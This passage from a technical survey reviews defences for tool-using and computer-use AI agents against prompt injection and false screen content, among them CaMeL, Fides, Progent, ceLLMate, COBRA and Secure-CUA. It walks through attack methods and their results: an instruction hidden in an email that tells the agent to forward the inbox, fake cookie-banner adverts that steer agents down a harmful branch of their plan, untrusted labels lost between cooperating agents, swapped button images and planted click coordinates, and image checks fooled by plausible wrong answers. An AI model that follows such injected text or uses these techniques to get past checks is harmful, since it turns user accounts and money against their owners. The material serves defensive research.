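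On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic, undefended agent. Fides cut this to 21 without policy checks and to zero with them. With the checks on, the Fides agent completed 41% to 59% of the tasks in each of the four settings, compared with 70% to 99% for the basic agent. The gap was smaller with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model than GPT-4o, and would probably be smaller still with current models.

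*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. In its main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that allow this. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Progent blocks the agent's attempt to do so because no rule allows it to send email.

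An attacker might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposed set of rules with the current one. Progent adopts the new rules automatically only if the current rules already allow every call that the new ones allow. Any other change needs approval.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. That test simulated a careless user who approved every expansion of permissions, so the result mainly reflects how well the model wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that the review would be manageable. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which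 people find hard to write. A solver can prove that new rules are narrower than the old ones, but not that the old ones suited the task.

ceLLMate, by Meng and colleagues, checks the HTTP requests that a browser sends to a website, because a click has a clear meaning at that level. The site's developers publish a list that matches requests to actions such as "view cart" and "place order". A browser extension allows or blocks each request, regardless of which button the agent clicked. A language model chooses the permissions for each task from a ready-made set, using only the user's request and the descriptions of the permissions, and the user confirms the choice. The models tested chose correctly for more than 94% of tasks.

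Their spending limit shows how a check on actions can still depend on an observation. In their Amazon example, the order request omits the total price, so the extension reads it from the checkout page. The shop produces this figure, which makes it harder to falsify than a seller's price label. The extension still has to find the right number, and that number has to be up to date. The limit also needs a counter, because an agent limited to $50 per order could place two $49 orders.

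| Design | What it checks | What a false observation can still do |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Tool calls in a fixed plan, and where their arguments came from | Supply a wrong value that the policy accepts |
| Fides | Labels on each tool call and its arguments | Produce a wrong summary or yes-or-no answer |
| Progent | The tool's name and arguments | Make the agent choose a worse permitted option |
| ceLLMate | Each HTTP request | Put harmful text in a permitted comment |

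CaMeL and Fides can catch a suspicious recipient because they record where the address came from. Progent and ceLLMate do not record where data came from, but developers can add them to an existing agent with less redesign. None of the four fully covers an agent that operates a whole desktop. Progent's rules do not apply to graphical interfaces, and ceLLMate cannot check a click that sends no HTTP request, such as one that deletes a local file. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer use but left out its data policies because a click has no fixed meaning. Their agent follows its plan but is still vulnerable to branch steering, in which false observations lead it to take a harmful branch of that plan.

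### Every route to the same effect

An agent can sometimes share a file in several ways: clicking a button, typing a command, calling an application programming interface (API), running a script, or using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to offer tools to AI agents. If the guard covers only the button, the agent can still share the file by typing the command. It may do this without intending to evade the guard, because agents often try another method when one fails.

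In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) studied 12 effects, such as deleting a document or granting access, with five routes to each. They worked out how different guards would handle 1,732 scenarios built from these 60 routes. A guard on the graphical interface alone gave the right result in 576 scenarios, but 480 of those were legitimate requests that needed no blocking. It correctly stopped only 96 forbidden requests.

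Applying the same policy to every route raised the score to 1,440. The other 292 scenarios involved more than a single forbidden request. In some, the agent got approval on one route and tried to use it on another, where the default settings might differ. In others, the file or its permissions changed after approval. The rest combined two actions that were each allowed, such as reading a confidential document through one interface and sending a message to an outsider through another.

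Zhu and Wang's full protocol handled all 1,732 scenarios. It translates each request into a standard description of its effect, issues an approval that works on one route only, and checks everything again just before the action takes effect. The scenarios came from the researchers' own rules, so the scores show which cases each guard misses, not how often those cases occur in practice. The protocol also relies on a trustworthy source for the current state and a complete list of routes, so the guarantee does not cover a command that someone forgets to list.

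Messages between agents can give attackers another route. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL's separation of planning from reading, but without data policies. The researchers asked the system to summarise job applications from a database and send the summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker had placed an instruction in the database to send a copy by email.

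The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans. The coordinator then included the summary, which contained the attacker's instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The text had lost its untrusted label when it passed from one agent to the next, so the messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

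On a larger benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL protection. A version that sent untrusted data between agents through a separate channel reduced the rate to 0.0%. The 0.2% rate may understate the risk from attacks designed around this weakness.

### Hostile code on a helicopter

Capabilities can protect aircraft too. The microkernel seL4, a small operating-system core, gives programs access to memory and devices only through capabilities. Its developers have a computer-checked proof that the code enforces these limits, given certain assumptions about the hardware. In the 2010s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded seL4's use in drones through the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Engineers installed it on a small quadcopter and on the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little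 Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

DARPA then had professional hackers attack the aircraft. In the best-known test, they started with full control of a section of the helicopter's computer that ran ordinary Linux software and handled the camera. They could crash that section, but they could not break out of it or interfere with the flight controls.

Public accounts of the HACMS tests describe attacks on software and communications, but not false satellite signals or sound aimed at a gyroscope. seL4's proof does not cover such sensor attacks either. The flight software has permission to read its sensors and command the motors. If it receives a false position, it can steer the helicopter off course without exceeding that permission.

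How much a hijacked camera program can affect the flight depends on how the rest of the aircraft uses its data. Under seL4, the program cannot send commands to the rotors. But if the flight software used the camera's pictures to choose a landing site, the program could influence the flight by sending false pictures through a connection that the designers had deliberately given it.

### When a permitted action does not fit the facts

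A permission check can show that an action is allowed, but not that the facts justify it. In an example from Costa and colleagues, Fides can safely summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, because the emails cannot change the recipient or add another action. But one of the emails could contain an instruction to produce an empty summary, and the colleague would then receive a blank message even though every check had passed. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent could not send a summary of untrusted emails.

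Shi and colleagues exclude a similar attack from Progent's scope. If a user asks an agent to choose and buy a product, a seller can manipulate the agent into preferring theirs. The agent needs permission to buy any of the reasonable options, so even the narrowest permissions that allow it to do the task also allow it to buy the seller's product.

An agent can also act without the relevant facts when nobody is attacking it. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked for a new password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. Fides had hidden the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The model looked at the amounts, decided a large one was suspicious, and changed the password without reading the descriptions. The policy allowed this because the decision rested only on trusted data. The benchmark counted the task as a success, but by the same reasoning, the model would have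 changed the password after an ordinary rent payment.

Permissions can limit the damage from such mistakes. If the kettle buyer's card allows one payment of up to $50, the $80 charge will fail, but a false claim that the kettle works on the local voltage can still cost up to $50. To prevent that loss, the agent would need reliable information about the kettle.

Limits on permissions are most useful against false observations when the worst permitted action does little harm or is easy to reverse. A shopping agent can often do its job within such limits, but a drone has to be able to descend, and descending at the wrong height can destroy it.

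## Can an attacker steer an agent that never leaves its approved plan?

CaMeL's planner writes its program without reading the user's email, and the program can be short because a tool such as "fetch the latest email" returns a known kind of result. Planning for a screen is much harder because the planner has no information about whether a browser is open, which page it shows, or whether a notice is covering a button the agent needs. The planner must therefore write instructions for each possibility in advance, and anyone who controls part of the screen can influence which instructions the agent follows.

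### Writing a plan without seeing the screen

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer use in a system called CaMeL-NOVA, short for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action". In one of their test tasks, the user asks the agent to browse "the natural products database" while the browser is showing drugs.com, a site about medicines. The planner receives the request but does not know what the browser is showing. Its plan repeats three steps:

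1. **Observe.** The perception model writes a short description of the screen.
2. **Verify.** A language model compares this description with a guess that the planner wrote beforehand, such as "we are viewing a website". It answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. **Act.** Ordinary software follows the branch for that answer. If a website is open, the plan looks for the site's own search box. If the desktop is empty, it opens a browser. The perception model supplies the coordinates for each click, and the software checks whether the screen changed afterwards.

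The planner never receives the answers, so text on a page cannot add another branch.

Some routines, such as dismissing a cookie notice or retrying a failed click, appear in almost every web task. Foerster and colleagues put advice on these in the planner's standing instructions. This made the plans more reliable but also easier for an attacker to predict.

They compared the plans for OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice, with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo.

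| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's reading of untrusted content | 1.9 | 24.2 |

About half the steps in an OSWorld plan are fallbacks that do not run on a given attempt. The last row roughly measures an attacker's opportunities, since a false answer at any of those 24 points could send the agent down the wrong branch of the plan.

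The plans often need more than one attempt to work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the OSWorld tasks as an ordinary agent. Under CaMeL-NOVA, it solved 31 of those 109 (28.4%) on a single attempt and 62 (56.9%) at least once in five attempts. UI-TARS, a small open model, solved 60 of 339 tasks by itself on one attempt. With CaMeL-NOVA, it solved 51 on one attempt and 77 within three, so its apparent improvement came from the extra attempts.

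A best-of-five score is a fair measure only if someone can recognise the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm. An agent editing a spreadsheet can restore the original file and start again, but one that has paid the wrong person may be unable to reverse the payment.

Other researchers measured larger losses. Choudhary and colleagues found that CaMeL-NOVA completed 13.17% of 400 web tasks, compared with 55.12% for an ordinary agent. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, report 18.5% on another benchmark, compared with 86.2% for their own design. Each team was promoting its own rival system and may have spent less effort tuning this one.

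Foerster and colleagues expect better planners to narrow the gap. None of these tests used the model that OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes as state of the art on computer use. But Choudhary and colleagues used three frontier models from 2026, which suggests that a stronger planner would not close the gap on its own. Even a very capable planner has to guess what is on the screen if it cannot see it.

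### The fake cookie banner

Most plans for web tasks contain a step such as "if a cookie notice covers the page, click the button that accepts it". Foerster and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this step with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The perception model misclassifies the advertisement as a cookie notice and returns its position. The software then follows the plan's branch for cookie notices and clicks the advertisement, which opens the attacker's website.

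The researchers named this "branch steering". The agent performs only actions in its plan, and the advertisement does not have to tell it to do anything.

The kettle purchase shows which kind of integrity fails. A minimal plan might be:

price = the price shown on the page

if price ≤ 50, order the kettle; otherwise, leave the page

If a false label lists an $80 kettle at $45, the agent orders it. Control-flow integrity holds because ordering the kettle is one of the two planned outcomes. Data-flow integrity fails because the attacker used the label to influence how the user's money was spent. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise count the choice between existing branches as steering, not as a breach of control flow.

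Data-flow integrity allows the influence that the plan intended, and the user asked the agent to look at the price and decide. But when the screen shows false information, it is hard to tell intended influence from other influence.

The harm an attacker can do depends on the plan. Foerster and colleagues point out that one false answer about a cookie notice can send the agent to the wrong site or leave it stuck. Stealing money is harder because the plan must already include a payment, the agent must be logged in at the right moment, and the attacker must produce at least two consistent false answers, such as one about the recipient field and one about the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something and then sends something.

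*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) formalizes this idea for information leaks. It compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they could not learn from the reference agent. Suppose a user lets an assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who obtains the calendar through an injected instruction has gained nothing by this standard, because a genuine request would have produced the same calendar. An agent can therefore meet the standard and still reveal a lot of information if its plan allows it.

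Evidence from agents that use tools instead of a screen also suggests that a fixed plan does little to stop false data. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo and GPT-5.2 to test attacks in which untrusted text passes for trusted information, such as the name of a message's sender. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against an agent with no added defence, so the model had become good at ignoring commands, but the false data succeeded 49.1% of the time.

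These attacks still succeeded 40.7% of the time against an agent that made its plan first. They succeeded 25.0% of the time against CaMeL without its data policies, the form that Foerster and colleagues adapted. A strict version of CaMeL reduced the figure to zero by tracking the indirect influence of untrusted data as well as the data itself, but it completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the agent with no added defence.

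### Why a second look did not help

An obvious remedy for false perception is to check it. Foerster and colleagues tried two checks on the fake cookie notice.

The first check compared the screenshot with the page's code. The code labels the frame around a simple image advertisement "Advertisement", so a click that lands there while the agent is looking for a cookie notice is suspicious. But some advertising formats let the advertiser supply code as well as a picture. An attacker can use that code to describe the advertisement as a cookie notice, and the check then compares a picture and code that both came from the attacker.

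The second check added a model from a different company, which received the screenshot, the perception model's answer and the original instruction. The researchers hoped that an image designed to fool one model would not fool the other. They bypassed the check with an image that made the perception model give a wrong but plausible answer. When asked to find a natural products database, the perception model chose the page for a particular drug and explained that the drug was a natural product. This explanation fitted the instruction, which gave the second model little basis for rejecting the answer.

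The first check caught six of ten attacks that used simple image advertisements, and the second caught five of ten that used advertisements with their own code. On 17 harmless tasks, the first check raised four false alarms and the second raised three, nearly all of them about genuine cookie notices. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an undefended agent, and adding both checks raised that to 6.57 times as many.

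The checks shared a source with the thing they were checking, like the two GPS receivers on the Dan Air flight. More accurate vision might not have helped much either, because an advertisement can look exactly like a cookie notice. The two differ in who put them on the page and where a click leads, and software can check where a click leads without interpreting the image.

### Limits attached to each branch

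Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, built a system on that principle. Their design, COBRA, lets the perception model choose a branch but limits what the agent can do once it is there. It works as follows:

1. The user approves descriptions of the websites and tools that the agent may use. A site description lists the site's operations, such as placing an order, with the web address and data fields for each. COBRA stores a digital fingerprint of the approved version and asks again if the description changes.
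2. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and the approved descriptions, before the agent looks at any page. If the task needs a security-critical value that the request does not supply, such as an account to pay, and no source named in the plan can establish it, COBRA asks the user at this point.
3. Ordinary code lists every branch and the value that decides it. The planner then gives each branch its own limits, which cover the sites and tools the agent may contact and the values it may send.
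4. During the task, the perception model reads the screen and has to answer in a fixed form, such as a number for a price. It may also report that the answer is not visible. Ordinary code uses the answer to select a branch.
5. A component called the Branch Resolution Hub works out which limits now apply. A branch inside another branch inherits the outer one's limits, and permissions end when the agent leaves the branch that granted them.
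6. Two filters inspect what the agent sends, one for web requests and one for MCP tool calls. They block anything that breaks the current limits.

COBRA's web filter is a modified version of ceLLMate, a browser filter by Meng and colleagues. ceLLMate applies one set of permissions to a whole task, while COBRA changes the permissions as the task proceeds. Suppose an agent has to compare two shops and buy from the cheaper one. A single set of permissions would have to allow orders from both shops throughout, so a confused agent could place both. Under COBRA, choosing one shop's branch of the plan rules out an order from the other.

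For the kettle, the planner could let the "order" branch send one order to the approved shop, with no more than $50 in the price field. The "leave" branch would have no permission to order anything. Four false observations then have different results:

| What the agent sees | What it tries to send | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice | A request to the attacker's site | Blocked, because the plan does not include that site |
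| A false $45 label on an $80 kettle | An order with $80 in the price field | Blocked, because $80 is over the limit |
| A false $45 label on an $80 kettle | An order with only an item number | Allowed, and the user pays $80 |
| A false $95 label on a $45 kettle | Nothing | No purchase |

In the second case, the label has caused the perception model to make an error and the agent is on the wrong branch, but the user loses no money. In the third, the same label costs the user $80. The two cases differ only in whether the shop's software includes the price in the order request. The fourth case could benefit a rival seller, and COBRA would not intervene because leaving the page is always within the limits.

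### How well COBRA works

Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on STEER-Bench, a benchmark they built for branch steering and related attacks. The benchmark has 101 tasks in areas such as bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medicine doses. Some tasks appear with several attacks, for a total of 199 attack cases. COBRA blocked all 199.

Ordinary agents could run only 74 of these cases, because the rest involve MCP tools or approved descriptions they do not use. On those 74, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% of the time against a plain dual-model agent, which has a separate planner and perception model but no limits on its branches. Separating the two models therefore made little difference to attacks that work inside the plan. The standard agent ran on UI-TARS, so its result does not show how the leading commercial agents would have done.

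COBRA's perfect score needs careful interpretation. The same researchers designed the system and the benchmark, and they counted an attack as successful when a harmful action reached the web or tool boundary in violation of the limits in force there. COBRA enforces its limits at that same boundary. Under this criterion, harm that never appeared in a request could not count against COBRA.

The result still has some value, because COBRA had to generate its own limits from each request. When its components were switched off one at a time, between 55% and 100% of the attacks aimed at the disabled component succeeded. The limits blocked a legitimate action four times in 138 harmless cases.

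A test on WASP, a web-attack benchmark built by other researchers, shows how much COBRA depends on site descriptions. Without them, COBRA can limit which sites the agent contacts but not what it does there, and 14 of 19 attacks succeeded, all by misusing a site the agent was allowed to visit. In one, the user wanted to comment on a GitLab issue, and the injected text led the agent to request a new access key on a different project. With approved site descriptions, COBRA blocked all 19 attacks.

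Few websites publish such descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that drafts them by exploring a site, and its drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 web tasks in one set and 18 of 26 in another. A person still has to review each draft and keep it up to date. The site's owner is best placed to do this, but an owner who earns money by showing advertisements to people may not want to make the site easier for agents to use.

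COBRA also completes fewer tasks than an ordinary agent that uses the same model. The researchers gave each system up to five attempts at 361 desktop tasks.

| Models | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-5 in both roles | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| UI-TARS, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |

The last row favours COBRA because its planner is a much stronger model than the agent it is compared with. With Sonnet-5, the loss was greatest on spreadsheets, where completion fell from 74% to 30%. In the code editor VS Code, COBRA completed 78% of tasks, compared with 61% for the ordinary agent. A planner can probably predict an application's menus more easily than the contents of a spreadsheet.

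Single attempts were again much weaker. GPT-5 with UI-TARS completed 78 tasks (21.6%) on the first attempt. Having the planner write five plans and merge them into one raised this to 105 tasks (29.1%), but also raised the average cost per task from $0.33 to $0.59. With Sonnet-5 in both roles, COBRA cost $0.63 per task and the ordinary agent cost $0.29, although COBRA's figure includes repeated attempts and the ordinary agent's covers only one.

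### When the deciding fact is only on the screen

COBRA can make a false observation harmless if the resulting request reveals the error, as an $80 order does under a $50 limit. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot do this when the order contains only item numbers. COBRA would then have to read the total from the screen, where a figure in an advertisement or a review might look just like the shop's price, so it has no deterministic way to check the spending limit.

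The shop could solve this problem by marking the total in the page's code, so that a filter like the one by Meng and colleagues could read it there instead of from a picture. The shop could also include the total in the order request, or the user's bank could enforce the limit when the payment arrives. Each of these options puts the price where ordinary software can check it, and each requires cooperation from someone other than the agent's developer.

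Seip and colleagues apply a similar idea to facts other than prices. In their system, a value from an untrusted part of the screen must match an expectation that comes only from trusted sources, and whatever produces the expectation never receives the value. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. The planner can list suitable packages from its own knowledge, and ordinary code then checks whether termcolor is on the list. An attacker who edits the post can make the check fail but cannot make an unlisted package pass.

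Restricting the form of an answer does not achieve this, because a false price is still a number.

Some facts have only one source. Suppose the user tells the agent to buy a $40 kettle only if reviewers say it is quiet. The seller may have written the reviews, and the planner has no other information about the noise. The order is identical whether the reviews are honest or fake, so a filter that examines only orders has to allow it in both cases or block it in both. This is the situation in Alglave and Cousot's proof about guards that cannot distinguish two worlds.

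The same problem appeared in COBRA's tests. COBRA could not block two further WASP attacks that depended on the wording of a comment the agent had permission to post. It also could not block the 13 cases, out of 1,223 in a benchmark of malicious tools, in which the harmful call was identical to the legitimate one and only the tool's hidden behaviour differed.

A spending limit caps the loss on a noisy kettle, but some payments have no useful limit. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to return a tenant's deposit if the emailed photographs show an undamaged flat. Even if the photographs are fake, the agent pays the right person the right amount, and any limit strict enough to block that payment would also block refunds to honest tenants.

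## How can a correctly chosen action reach the wrong target?

An agent can judge photographs correctly, decide on the right response, and still click the wrong button, because a click activates whatever is at its coordinates, even if the agent meant to press something else. Conversely, an agent deceived by fake photographs can still return a deposit to the person it meant to pay.

### Choosing an action and finding its target

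Choudhary and colleagues divide each step of a computer-use agent's work into two stages:

a = Generate(instruction, history, o)

l = Ground(a, o)

As before, *o* is the agent's view of the screen, *a* is its intended action, and *l* is the executed commands. In the first stage, the agent describes the target in words. In the second stage, called grounding, it has to find that target on the screen.

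Bob, the shopkeeper, wants a customer's review copied into a product's Description field. The correct action is Type("Description Field", v), where v is the text of the review. Grounding turns this action into two commands, one to click inside the field and one to type v. The page also contains a Title field and an advertisement.

An attacker can interfere when the agent chooses an action or when it locates the target. A review containing an instruction to use the Title field may change the action the agent chooses. A misleading advertisement may change only the click coordinates, so that the agent chooses Description but clicks inside Title and enters the review in the product's name.

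A single model often handles both stages at once, which makes the difference easy to overlook. Permissions do little to prevent the second kind of attack, since Bob's agent is allowed to edit both fields. The request also looks like an ordinary product update, so a filter on outgoing requests could block it only if someone had added a rule that the title must stay the same.

Grounding is part of actuation because it carries out a decision, but it depends on perception because the agent has to find the target by looking. A drone's autopilot has less trouble with this because it reaches each motor through a fixed connection.

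### A deputy that misreads the screen

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, argue that a click on the wrong target is a security problem as well as a sign of poor performance. They extend Hardy's idea of the confused deputy to agents that identify their targets from pictures. The model receives a screenshot s′ and produces a click a = f(s′). A visual confused deputy event occurs when

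e_actual ≠ e_perceived

where e_perceived is the button or field that the model meant to click, and e_actual is the one at those coordinates on the real display.

The researchers give three causes. The model can misjudge where a button is, a compromised program can alter the screenshot before the model receives it, or the screen can change before the click arrives. Bob's advertisement doesn't fit neatly under any of them, because the screenshot is genuine and the model makes the error, but an attacker has provoked it.

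To demonstrate the second cause, the researchers built a dashboard like those security staff use to handle alerts. One button acknowledged an alert, and another, meant for administrators, reset login credentials. Their attack assumes that a malicious tool has compromised the software that carries screenshots to the model and clicks to the display. The compromised software swaps the images of the two buttons in the screenshot. The altered screenshot looks genuine because both images come from the real dashboard. A model that selects the acknowledge button will then give the coordinates of the reset button. When the researchers clicked there on the real display, a dialog for resetting credentials opened.

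The demonstration did not include a model. A model would presumably be fooled, since the altered picture contains no clue to the swap. It is less clear why an attacker would need the swap, because software that carries the model's clicks could send its own click to the reset button.

The swap is hard to detect because the screenshot, stated intention and click in the log would all agree. An auditor would discover it only with a separate capture from the display. The attack also relies on the dashboard letting a junior account press an administrator's button. If the server checked the account's role before resetting anything, the click would have no effect.

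### How often do agents miss?

Liu and colleagues argue that such an attack would be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes because, they say, agents already miss their targets 56.7% of the time. They cite *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) for this figure, but that paper contains no misclick rate. It measures how many tasks an agent completes, how well it uses tools and how many steps it takes. The best single model in the paper, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 43.3% of the tasks, so the 56.7% is probably the share that this model failed.

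Task success and aiming accuracy are different things. An agent with perfect aim can still fail a task because it misunderstands the task or runs out of steps, while one that misclicks can notice the error and finish. Task results have also improved. R&D World (2026) lists success rates of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, the benchmark that Jia and colleagues extended.

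ScreenSpot-Pro is a better measure of how accurately a model locates its target. In each of its 1,581 tasks, a model must find one target, often a tiny icon, in a screenshot of professional software. Liu and colleagues cited scores for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B and expected grounding errors to persist for the foreseeable future. OpenAI has since published much higher scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) presents a combination of smaller models that leads the benchmark's official ranking, although that ranking omits the highest scores for proprietary models.

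| System | Targets found on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% |
| GroundCascade | 85.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% |

Even GPT-6 Astra misses about one target in 14, though it would probably miss fewer in an ordinary web shop, where the buttons are larger. Accuracy depends heavily on the test. The model in *GroundingPI* (2026) found more than 96% of desktop icons on ScreenSpot-V2 but only 66% of the targets on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro.

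Long tasks give an agent many chances to miss its target. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, 2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks took Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 318 tool calls. If every call were a click and the agent hit its target 99.5% of the time, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.995³¹⁸, or about 80%. Many misses are harmless because they land on empty space or the agent corrects them, but one that lands on "Delete" instead of "Archive" may be harder to undo.

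An agent can get some warning of a miss by locating the target twice. Phoulady and Phoulady's system locates it first on the full screen and then in an enlarged part of the screen. If the two points are no more than 1% of the screen's width and height apart, the system accepts the second. Otherwise it consults another model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the first model's second point was wrong in 40.3% of the cases where the points disagreed and 9.8% of the cases where they agreed. Agreement was much more common, so those cases still accounted for 117 of the complete system's 232 errors.

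Enlarging the picture can also cause errors, because a close-up may cut off the toolbar or panel that identifies the target. Enlarging it corrected 184 wrong answers but made 42 right ones wrong.

None of these tests uses deceptive screenshots, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how well a model finds its target on a page designed to mislead it.

### Checking each click from outside the agent

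Liu and colleagues propose a separate classifier that checks each click before it takes effect. One part crops a small square of the screenshot around the click and compares it with pictures of dangerous buttons, such as a red "Delete All", and safe ones. The other part compares the model's written reasoning with descriptions of dangerous and safe actions. The classifier blocks the click if either part detects danger, and the whole check takes about 14 milliseconds.

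The researchers tested it on 260 real screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, simulating one correct click and three wrong ones on each. The best version let through 12.6% of the wrong clicks and blocked 11.2% of the correct ones.

False alarms matter more when most clicks are correct. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 clicks and 927 hit their target. At the same error rates, the classifier would stop about 64 of the 73 wrong clicks but also about 104 of the correct ones, so roughly six in ten alarms would be false. Real misclicks may also be harder to catch than simulated ones, since they probably often land on a neighbouring icon that looks similar. The classifier did worst in applications with small, similar toolbar icons.

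The image check cannot detect whether clicking a plain grey button is dangerous. In a test of 20 scenarios with buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", it flagged none of the ten dangerous ones. The reasoning check flagged all ten, but in these scenarios the agent's reasoning stated the danger openly, for example that the agent was sending stolen API credentials.

When an agent misclicks, its reasoning is harmless because it expects to press something else. If Bob's agent clicked inside Title, one part of the classifier would receive a picture of an ordinary text box and the other a plan to fill in Description, so both would probably let the click through. Another of the researchers' tests suggests the same limit. The classifier blocked all seven harmful clicks in a set of 13 scenarios, but the researchers judged that only one involved a mismatch between the intended and actual buttons, while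 the other six involved buttons that simply looked dangerous.

The classifier also needs its own trustworthy screenshot. Liu and colleagues treat the software around the model as untrusted, yet the classifier relies on a screenshot supplied to it. If that screenshot is the altered one, the square around the click shows "Acknowledge Alert", and the classifier will approve the click. In their tests, the classifier blocked clicks on the reset button even when the reasoning was harmless, so it must have received a picture of the real button.

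The researchers acknowledge that the classifier protects only partly against altered screenshots. Better protection would require capturing the display from outside the compromised software, perhaps from the system that hosts the agent's virtual machine. The model's reasoning would also need a secure route, because compromised software could rewrite it. Neither measure would help Bob, because the misleading page in his case is genuine.

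### Moving a click without changing the plan

A fixed plan does not protect grounding either. Choudhary and colleagues attacked CaMeL-NOVA, which they call CaMeL-CUA, on a test forum after the user had asked it to upvote a particular post. Its plan called a function that searches the screen for a described target and returns the coordinates, then clicked there.

The attacker posted a fake moderator's notice on the forum, claiming that the voting buttons had changed and that searching for them on the screen would give the wrong answer. The notice included coordinates presented as those of the requested upvote button, but they were those of another post's downvote button. In four of five runs, the agent downvoted that post.

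The agent followed the intended branch and its plan still described the upvote button, so this was not branch steering. The attacker changed only the numbers that identified the target. Choudhary and colleagues compare this with an old attack on ordinary software, in which an attacker overwrites a function's stored address so that the program makes the same call but runs a different function.

Five runs of one task show that the attack is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it would work elsewhere. The attacker also had to know where the other post's button would appear on the agent's screen. A request filter like COBRA's could probably have blocked the downvote if the request identified the post and the direction of the vote.

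### How Secure-CUA protects both stages

Secure-CUA, the researchers' design, divides each view of the screen into a trusted part, o_T, and an untrusted part, o_U. On Bob's page, the buttons and field labels are trusted, while the review and the advertisement are untrusted.

Removing all untrusted content would make Bob's task impossible, because the agent needs the review. Secure-CUA instead endorses the review for one use. It fixes two functions before reading anything untrusted. The first, f_end, determines what to take from the untrusted content, and the second, f_act, determines how the result may affect the action. Generation integrity requires that

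Generate(instruction, history, (o_T, o_U)) = f_act(o_T, f_end(o_U))

for any untrusted content the attacker may supply. In Bob's case, f_end returns the text v, and f_act places it in Type("Description Field", v). If the review contains the words "paste this into the Title field", the agent types those words into Description with the rest.

Grounding integrity concerns the object that the commands actually operate on, written Target[l]. If *d* is the object that the action describes, then for any untrusted content,

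Target[Ground(a, (o_T, o_U))] = Target[Ground(a, o_T)] = d

The first equality means that untrusted content does not affect where the click lands. The second means that the click lands on the intended object.

For Bob's task, Secure-CUA works as follows:

1. A browser extension covers the review and the advertisement with numbered blocks. A tag on each block gives details such as the kind of element and the approximate length of its text.
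2. The planner receives this masked page and writes a small program for the next action only. In plain words, the program might be "get the exact text in block 7 and type it into the Description field".
3. Ordinary software checks the program and runs it. A separate perception model reads block 7 and returns the text, which the software stores without showing it to the planner.
4. A grounding model receives the masked page and the words "Description Field", but not the review. It returns coordinates.
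5. The software checks that the coordinates belong to a field that accepts text, and that the screen still matches the one the planner used.
6. The software clicks the field and inserts the review. It masks the inserted text in later screenshots, so the review cannot reach the planner that way.

The cycle then starts again with a new view of the screen. Secure-CUA's planner can see the trusted menus and buttons and respond to them, unlike CaMeL-NOVA's planner.

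The small programs can contain branches. For example, to find a post by a certain author, a program can ask the perception model for the name in each numbered block and click the block whose name matches the user's request. The model's answers can determine which branch runs, but they cannot add a branch, reword a question or supply the description of a target.

### From one step to a whole task

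Choudhary and colleagues prove by induction that if generation integrity and grounding integrity hold at every step, and the software executes no other commands, then untrusted content has only its permitted influence throughout any finite task. Clark and Wilson's argument about certified programs also uses induction.

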